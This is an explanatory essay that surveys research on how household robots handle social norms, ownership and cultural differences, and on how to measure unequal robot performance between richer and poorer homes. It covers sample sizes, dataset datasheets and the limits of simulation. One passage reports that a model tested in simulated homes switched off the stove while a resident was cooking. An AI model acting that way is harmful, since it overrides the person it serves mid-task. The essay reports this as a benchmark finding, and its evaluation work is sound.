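Families leave most of their expectations unspoken. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how planning models handle this in *NormAct*, a set of 550 simulated scenes covering 11 kinds of task. In each scene, a model can reach its goal whether it follows or breaks a social norm that isn't in the instruction. For example, when the instruction is to mop a dirty floor, the model follows the norm only if it puts the mop back afterwards.

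The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%, and they did both in 20.3%. They never put the mop back or washed a dish after eating from it. When the instruction stated the rule, they put the mop back half the time and washed the dish 42.7% of the time. Across all tasks, stating the rule raised compliance to 63.8%.

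A further test with Gemini helps explain the failures. Giving it five general norms retrieved from a large database raised its compliance only from 21.6% to 24.5%. Describing the relevant facts, such as a running tap, raised it to 67.1% without any mention of a rule. Gemini seems to have been able to apply many of the norms already but failed to identify the facts that made them relevant. If so, giving a robot a longer list of the world's customs may achieve little unless it also learns what to look for.

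The norms are the researchers' own, and most of the team works at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. They say the norms aren't culturally universal. Turning off a running tap would please almost any household, but a host might be embarrassed if a guest got up to wash a plate. Several scenes also cast the model as a person who is hungry, tired or visiting a friend. Families may expect different manners from a machine, which doesn't need a chair and could reasonably do all the washing-up.

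*NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) compares norms across 16 countries using pairs of pictures that differ in one culturally important detail, such as a plate decorated with three fish or with four. In Japan, the plate with four fish would be an unfortunate gift because the word for "four" sounds like the word for "death". For each picture, a model has to classify the behaviour as meaningful, offensive or neutral in the named country. A pair counts as correct only if the model classifies both pictures correctly.

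Gemini 3 Flash did best of the 21 models, getting 25.3% of the 3,272 pairs right. Guessing would get about 11%. Models did worst on countries in southern Asia, South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and they had particular trouble recognising offensive behaviour. When written descriptions replaced the pictures, the best score rose to 45.3%, from GPT-5.2. The models therefore had trouble both seeing the important detail and knowing what it meant.

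These judgements come from people in the countries concerned, which makes them better evidence of local norms than a research team's own list. But the test used only 212 annotators, or about 13 per country. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers kept it only if a majority agreed on the labels. This helps make the test reliable, but it removes some of the customs that people within a country disagree about. Most of the pictures are AI-generated, and many show gifts, greetings and festivals rather than chores. Neither this test nor *NormAct* involved a real robot.

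A robot can know about a culture without knowing who owns what in a particular home. *PersONAL* (Ziliotto, Akkara and colleagues, 2025) gives a virtual robot a description of who owns what in a house, then a request such as "find Lily's backpack". The best navigation method tested succeeded in 28.9% of 2,020 episodes. People with the same camera images and controls succeeded in 63.5% of a sample of those episodes, and in 86% when they had seen a map first. In a small trial with a real robot in an office, a related method worked out the locations of five of 15 objects.

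Much of the difficulty was in finding the objects rather than understanding who owned them. Ziliotto and colleagues suspect that the descriptions were often too long or complex for the software that detects objects. The researchers assigned the owners, so the ownership doesn't reflect any real household. In one example, two people called Brycen and Roman own the fireplace. The harder episodes include shared objects, but they all depend on somebody being able to list the owners. In many families, most towels belong to whoever picks them up first, but one is reserved for a particular person.

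### Should robots learn from each household or from more cultures?

Companies could train robots on a wider range of cultures or have each robot learn from the household it works for. Learning from the household works better for choices that vary from one family to the next, such as which shelf the tea goes on. Broader training is more useful for expectations that people would never think to mention, since a family in Tokyo is unlikely to warn a new robot not to stand chopsticks upright in rice.

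The two approaches also help each other. A robot that learns from examples has to weigh them against what it already expects:

P(system | examples) ∝ P(examples | system) × P(system)

The last term is the robot's estimate of how common a system is before it sees any examples. Suppose a robot is deciding whether a new family sorts by use, like the Ahmeds, or by kind, like the Bergs, and that families follow their own system 95% of the time. The table shows the probability the robot would assign to sorting by use after seeing examples that fit only that system.

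| Share of families the robot expects to sort by use | After two examples | After four examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 27% | 99% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

A family with unusual habits therefore has to do more teaching. If the robot assigns zero probability to the family's system, examples can't change that, and in practice the family would have to teach it item by item. Training on more kinds of homes moves families up this table. The mix of homes doesn't have to match the world's proportions exactly, because even a small share of homes like theirs saves a family much of the work.

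The evidence for broader training is encouraging but modest. Yerukola and colleagues trained a small model on about 64,000 generated pictures with explanations of the customs they showed. Its score rose from 14.9% to 27.7%, slightly above Gemini's, with the largest gains in southern Asia, South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. But its score for Argentina fell by 11.5 points. TidyBot scored 91.2% on a much easier problem, which was to put away objects according to a consistent rule rather than to judge manners.

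For household chores, a company would probably do best to put the family's own instructions first and use broad training to make those instructions easier to give. The robot can start with a reasonable guess and ask when a mistake would be annoying or hard to undo. For example, it can guess which shelf a cup goes on but ask before pouring out leftover milk in a kosher kitchen, where using the meat sink by mistake may leave the family with an evening's work.

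*Humans Co-exist, So Must Embodied Artificial Agents* (Kuehn, La Delfa and colleagues, 2025) warns that people may end up adapting to robots that can't adapt to them. It argues that if many homes get the same robot with the same fixed habits, families will gradually change their routines to suit it and homes will become more alike, an effect it calls "steamrolling". Its main evidence is from writing, where one estimate is that 35% of computer science abstracts now have the style of a language model. Nobody has shown the same effect with household robots, and some adaptation is harmless, as when people buy dishwasher-safe plates. But adaptation could mislead developers. If the Ahmeds give up and start sorting by kind, the robot's records will suggest that they prefer it that way.

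Learning from the household has its own difficulties. The person who sets up the robot may not be the one who cooks, so a grandmother who has arranged the kitchen for forty years could find that her son-in-law's rules now apply there. A robot that learns by watching might also mistake a habit for a preference. If it sees that the daughter always does the ironing, it may keep bringing her the basket, whether or not anyone thinks the arrangement is fair.

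### A country is not a household

Giving robots a setting for each country would be simpler for companies, and tests that sort norms by country could encourage this. But Yerukola and colleagues themselves caution that a country is only a stand-in for culture, and that norms vary between regions and social groups.

If 70% of households in one country kept their eggs in the refrigerator and 40% did in another, a robot that followed the national majority would put the eggs in the wrong place in 30% of homes in the first country and 40% in the second. A robot that always used the refrigerator would be wrong in 30% and 60% of homes, respectively. Following the national majority would therefore help in the second country, but asking each family once would help far more in both.

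Some national defaults could cause more offence than having none. Most people in India eat meat, yet many Indian kitchens are strictly vegetarian, and in some of them a pan that has held meat is no longer fit to use. A robot set to "India" would be wrong in a great many homes whether it assumed the kitchen was vegetarian or not. The setting also would not help an Indian family in Chicago, whose robot would presumably arrive set to "United States".

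## How could unequal performance between homes be measured?

A team could send the same robot to do the same chores in two groups of homes, such as richer and poorer ones, and compare how often it succeeds. The team would need roughly 80 homes in each group to reliably detect a ten-percentage-point difference. π0.5's final test used three homes and Dobb-E's used ten. The team would also have to ask residents what they thought of the result, because a robot can finish a chore in a way they dislike.

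### What a dataset should record

Testers can't tell how unfamiliar a home is to a robot unless they know which homes it was trained on. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that whoever releases any dataset should answer a standard list of questions about it, including who collected the data, how much they were paid and whether the people in it consented. A datasheet for household recordings would need extra questions.

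| Record for each home | Reason |
|---|---|
| Country, and whether urban or rural | Lets others calculate representation ratios |
| Band of household spending, adjusted for purchasing power | Separates rich and poor homes in the same country |
| Floor area and number of residents | Shows how much room a robot would have |
| Stove, sink, water supply, refrigerator and height of work surfaces | Families with the same income may cook differently |
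| Who demonstrated, whether they live there and what instructions they had | Helps separate household habits from staged chores |
| Hours recorded, and whether anyone lives there | Distinguishes real homes from mock ones |

These details could expose the families. Ten countries, five spending bands and four sizes of home make 200 possible combinations, so a dataset of 200 homes would average one per combination. Anyone who recognised a kitchen in the footage could look up roughly how much the family lives on. Even with faces blurred, the footage could still show a view from a window or a box of medicine.

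*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that tests robots at 124 sites, including offices, libraries, factories and homes. It gives the street address and room number of an office in Shenzhen, but identifies some other sites only as "Real Homes in Malaysia". Leaving out the details protects the residents, but it means outsiders can't group those homes by income. A reasonable compromise would be to publish counts for broad groups, merge any group with fewer than about five homes, and let outside researchers use the detailed labels only under supervision.

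### Open the refrigerator, or keep the food cool?

The test should use a fixed list of chores, and their wording matters because a chore can name an object ("open the refrigerator") or a function ("keep this food cool"). Dollar Street raises the same problem by labelling photographs of cooling pots "refrigerator."

Suppose a robot works in 100 richer homes, all with refrigerators, and 100 poorer homes, of which 40 have refrigerators and 60 use clay coolers. It succeeds 90% of the time with a refrigerator in either group and 50% of the time with a clay cooler.

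| How the team scores the task | Richer homes | Poorer homes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| By object, leaving out homes without a refrigerator | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| By object, counting those homes as failures | 90% | 36% | 54 |
| By function | 90% | 66% | 24 |

A test can easily leave out homes by accident because they lack an object mentioned in the task. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated test of home assistants, uses a task only in homes that have the rooms, devices and objects mentioned in it, and where the robot can reach what it needs. About two-thirds of the combinations of home and task qualify. This rule makes sense for testing whether an assistant can do a task at all, but it can hide the homes where the robot would be least useful.

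The function-based score is closest to what a family would care about, so it should be the main result. The team should also record which object the robot used, because a 24-point gap caused entirely by clay coolers needs a different remedy from one that affects every chore. The task list could start from Nwatu and colleagues' atlas, which links 46 functions, such as providing heat for cooking, to 288 objects that people use for them.

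Tasks defined by their function, such as keeping milk cool, are harder to score. The team has to decide in advance whether covering the milk with a wet cloth in the shade counts, preferably with advice from people who keep milk this way.

### How many homes are enough?

Suppose the robot succeeds 80% of the time in one group of homes and 70% in the other. If every trial were independent, the number needed in each group would be:

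n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 291

The 1.96 sets the 5% significance level. If the groups were the same, chance would produce a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time. The 0.84 adds enough margin for the test to detect a true ten-point gap 80% of the time. The middle bracket adds the variance of a single trial in each group (0.16 and 0.21). The last term is the squared gap, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many trials.

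Gao and colleagues report that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials. A gap of the same size takes more trials to detect when the success rates are closer to half, because outcomes vary more.

Trials in the same home aren't independent, though. If a drawer handle defeats the robot once, it will probably do so again. Suppose the within-home correlation is 0.2, which means that a fifth of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between homes. With an average success rate of 80%, the rates of individual homes would then have a standard deviation of about 18 points. For *m* trials per home and a correlation of ρ, the team must multiply the number of trials by:

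1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten trials per home, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The team therefore needs 291 × 2.8 ≈ 815 trials in 82 homes per group. Running more trials in each home reduces the number of homes needed only modestly.

| Trials per home | Homes per group | Trials per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 291 | 291 |
| 5 | 105 | 525 |
| 10 | 82 | 820 |
| 20 | 70 | 1,400 |
| 50 | 63 | 3,150 |

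Even with unlimited trials per home, the team would need at least 59 homes in each group. Ten trials per home is a sensible compromise because moving a robot to another home takes much longer than repeating a chore.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. The team would need 43 homes per group if it were 0.05, and 134 if it were 0.4. A pilot study could provide a rough estimate before the team recruits everyone.

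The team might also be able to stop testing early if the gap is large. Gao and colleagues cite a method for comparing models that checks results as they come in and needs up to 32% fewer trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends this approach to scores for partly finished tasks. But *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated test of industrial robots, warns that such methods must account for dependence between trials, which in household tests means treating each home, rather than each trial, as the unit of analysis.

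### Reporting the worst group

An average can hide a group of homes where the robot does badly. If a robot has an 88% success rate in 90 test homes from one group and a 58% success rate in ten from another, the average is 85%. A team should therefore publish the success rate and number of homes for each group, and draw attention to the lowest rate.

In a small test, the lowest group result will look bad even if the robot performs equally well in every group. Suppose there are six groups, and the robot's true success rate is 80% in all of them. With eight homes per group and five trials per home, the lowest of the six results would average about 69%. With 82 homes per group and ten trials per home, it would average about 77%. The worst group's result therefore needs a margin of error that accounts for its being chosen as the lowest of several.

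Comparing more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a team compares five groups with a sixth and divides the 5% significance level equally among the five comparisons, each group needs about 122 homes instead of 82. A first study would do better to compare richer and poorer homes in one country than to spread the same number of homes across six regions.

### How current tests compare

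*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* tested models in eight places, with five trials in each. If results from the same place have a correlation of 0.2, those 40 trials give about as much information as 22 independent ones. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect a drop in success rate from 80% to about 42%, but not a much smaller drop. The design suited the study's purpose, which was to compare models in the same rooms. The researchers warn against comparing results from different batches of tests, because the rooms and starting positions may differ.

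Many robot experiments are smaller still. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, found that 89 of 113 papers tested a real robot, but 19 of those 89 did not report the number of trials. Among the papers that reported trials per condition, the most common number was ten. *RoboLab* (2026) calculates that ten trials leave a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%, and recommends at least 100 trials per task for fine comparisons.

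*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends publishing counts as well as percentages. In its example, one model succeeds in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17. The first model's success rate is nearly 19 points higher, but if every success rate was equally likely beforehand, there is still about an 11% chance that the second model is really better. This guidance is mostly about comparing models, but Gao and colleagues' advice to calculate uncertainty by site would also suit a comparison of homes.

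Researchers have also begun to test robots in many more places. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities, five of them in the United States, chose their own tasks and settings. For each comparison, an evaluator ran two models in turn from nearly the same starting position, without knowing which was which, then scored both and chose a favourite. The 612 comparisons ranked the models more accurately than a conventional test with fixed tasks.

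Testing two models in the same place works well for ranking them, because a kitchen that is equally hard for both hardly affects which one wins. But a study of unequal performance needs to measure how hard each kitchen is.

*RoboColosseum* comes closer, because it keeps each model's successes and failures and estimates how hard each task was:

P(success) = σ(ability of model − difficulty of task)

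Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Researchers could subtract a third term for the type of home. If that term were 0.54 for poorer homes, a model with an 80% chance of success elsewhere would have a 70% chance there. But evaluators choose tasks they consider feasible and rate the difficulty themselves. Choosing easier chores in a cramped kitchen, or rating the same chore as harder there, could hide the effect of the home. A fixed task list would avoid the first problem, and using the same difficulty estimate for a chore in every home would avoid the second.

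Nguyen and colleagues completed 5,699 comparisons, each with two robot runs, in 41 days with up to 30 full-time operators. A study of two groups of 82 homes needs only 1,640 runs, which is feasible. Recruiting 164 families and carrying a robot into each home is harder.

Low success rates are a bigger obstacle. In the *RoboColosseum* tests without task-specific training, no system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task, which leaves little room for a worse result in poorer homes. In a separate test, with models trained on 100 demonstrations per task recorded at the test site, a humanoid in a Malaysian home still never managed to put a plate in a rack.

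Partial credit can reveal differences between homes even when no robot finishes the task, but it can also give points for steps that are no use to a family. In the plate task, for example, the first of the five steps was walking forward. For now, researchers comparing homes would learn more from simple chores that robots finish at least half the time in at least one place.

### Cheaper substitutes

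The least expensive method is to test the robot's vision encoder on photographs. A team can cover thousands of homes in an afternoon, but the test won't show whether the robot can grip a wet basin or reach a pot on the floor.

**Local object kits** would fill part of that gap. A team could buy basins, brooms and cooking pots in several countries and send them to a laboratory. The robot would have to handle real weights and surfaces, though on a clear table under good lighting.

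Gao and colleagues describe an automated robot station that runs about 850 drawer trials a day with almost no human help. But all of those trials happen in one place. If results from the same place have a correlation of 0.2, the 850 trials would provide about as much information about homes in general as five independent trials.

**Reconstructed homes in simulation** let researchers vary the layout as well as the objects. ElMallah and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, a model with public weights, in ten simulated homes besides their main one. It passed 42.0% of the tasks, compared with 60.3% for the same mix of tasks in the main home. In seven of eight homes, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking, a mistake it hadn't made in the main home under the same test settings.

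That is a large drop, even though the team had confirmed that a scripted assistant could complete every task. But the homes came from Swiss floor plans, and the team rejected, among others, plans with no refrigerator in the kitchen. The simulation also tested the assistant's decisions much more than its movements, because the software controlled the details of how the arms and wheels moved.

Simulated scores for movement can be badly wrong. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a model that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 real ones on the same task. Newer methods can do much better. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a method in which a video model predicts the results of a robot's actions and GPT-5 judges whether the task succeeded. Across six robot models, the predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983. That is good evidence that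 the method can rank models, but it could still overestimate the success rates of all six in a kind of kitchen that is rare in the video model's training data.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) asks whether a few real trials and many simulated ones can together support valid conclusions. One way to combine them is to correct the simulated average by the error found in homes tested both ways:

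estimate = simulated average + average of (real score − simulated score)

The team would need to make this correction separately for each group. Suppose the simulator overstates success by 5 points in richer homes and 25 in poorer ones. If all the real trials take place in richer homes, the team will subtract 5 points from both groups' scores and underestimate the gap by 20 points. Simulation can therefore reduce the number of real trials needed in poorer homes, but it can't replace them all.

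### Would the residents keep the result?

To measure preference mismatch, someone should ask the residents whether they would leave the robot's work as it is or change something. The share of trials that produce a result the family keeps is:

P(kept) = P(finished) × P(kept, if finished)

A test that records only whether a robot finishes its chores can miss a gap between two groups of homes. Suppose the robot finishes 80% of chores in both groups, but residents keep 90% of the finished work in one group and 60% in the other. Residents then keep the robot's work for 72% of all chores in the first group and 48% in the second.

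Atreya and colleagues' results suggest that progress scores miss differences people notice. Their evaluators regularly gave two models the same score but clearly preferred one, for example because it moved more quickly or confidently. But the evaluators didn't have to live with the robot, and a family with a sleeping baby might prefer the slower model.

Some residents will be too polite to criticise a robot in front of the people who brought it, so someone from outside the team should ask for their opinion of its work, after they have had time to open the cupboards. Someone could also visit the next day to check whether the residents have moved anything. The person who usually does the chore should answer first, and the interviewer should record any disagreement between residents instead of averaging their answers.

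Groups may also differ in how readily they complain, or in how much a short instruction leaves unsaid. To check for this, the team could give the same chores and instructions to a human helper who doesn't know the household. If residents keep 95% of the helper's work in one group and 65% in the other, much of the gap in the robot's results probably has little to do with the robot.

If residents say they would change something, the interviewer should also ask why. A chipped cup points to a problem with the robot's grip, while a clean cup on the wrong shelf means that nobody told the robot where the family keeps its cups, or that the robot forgot.
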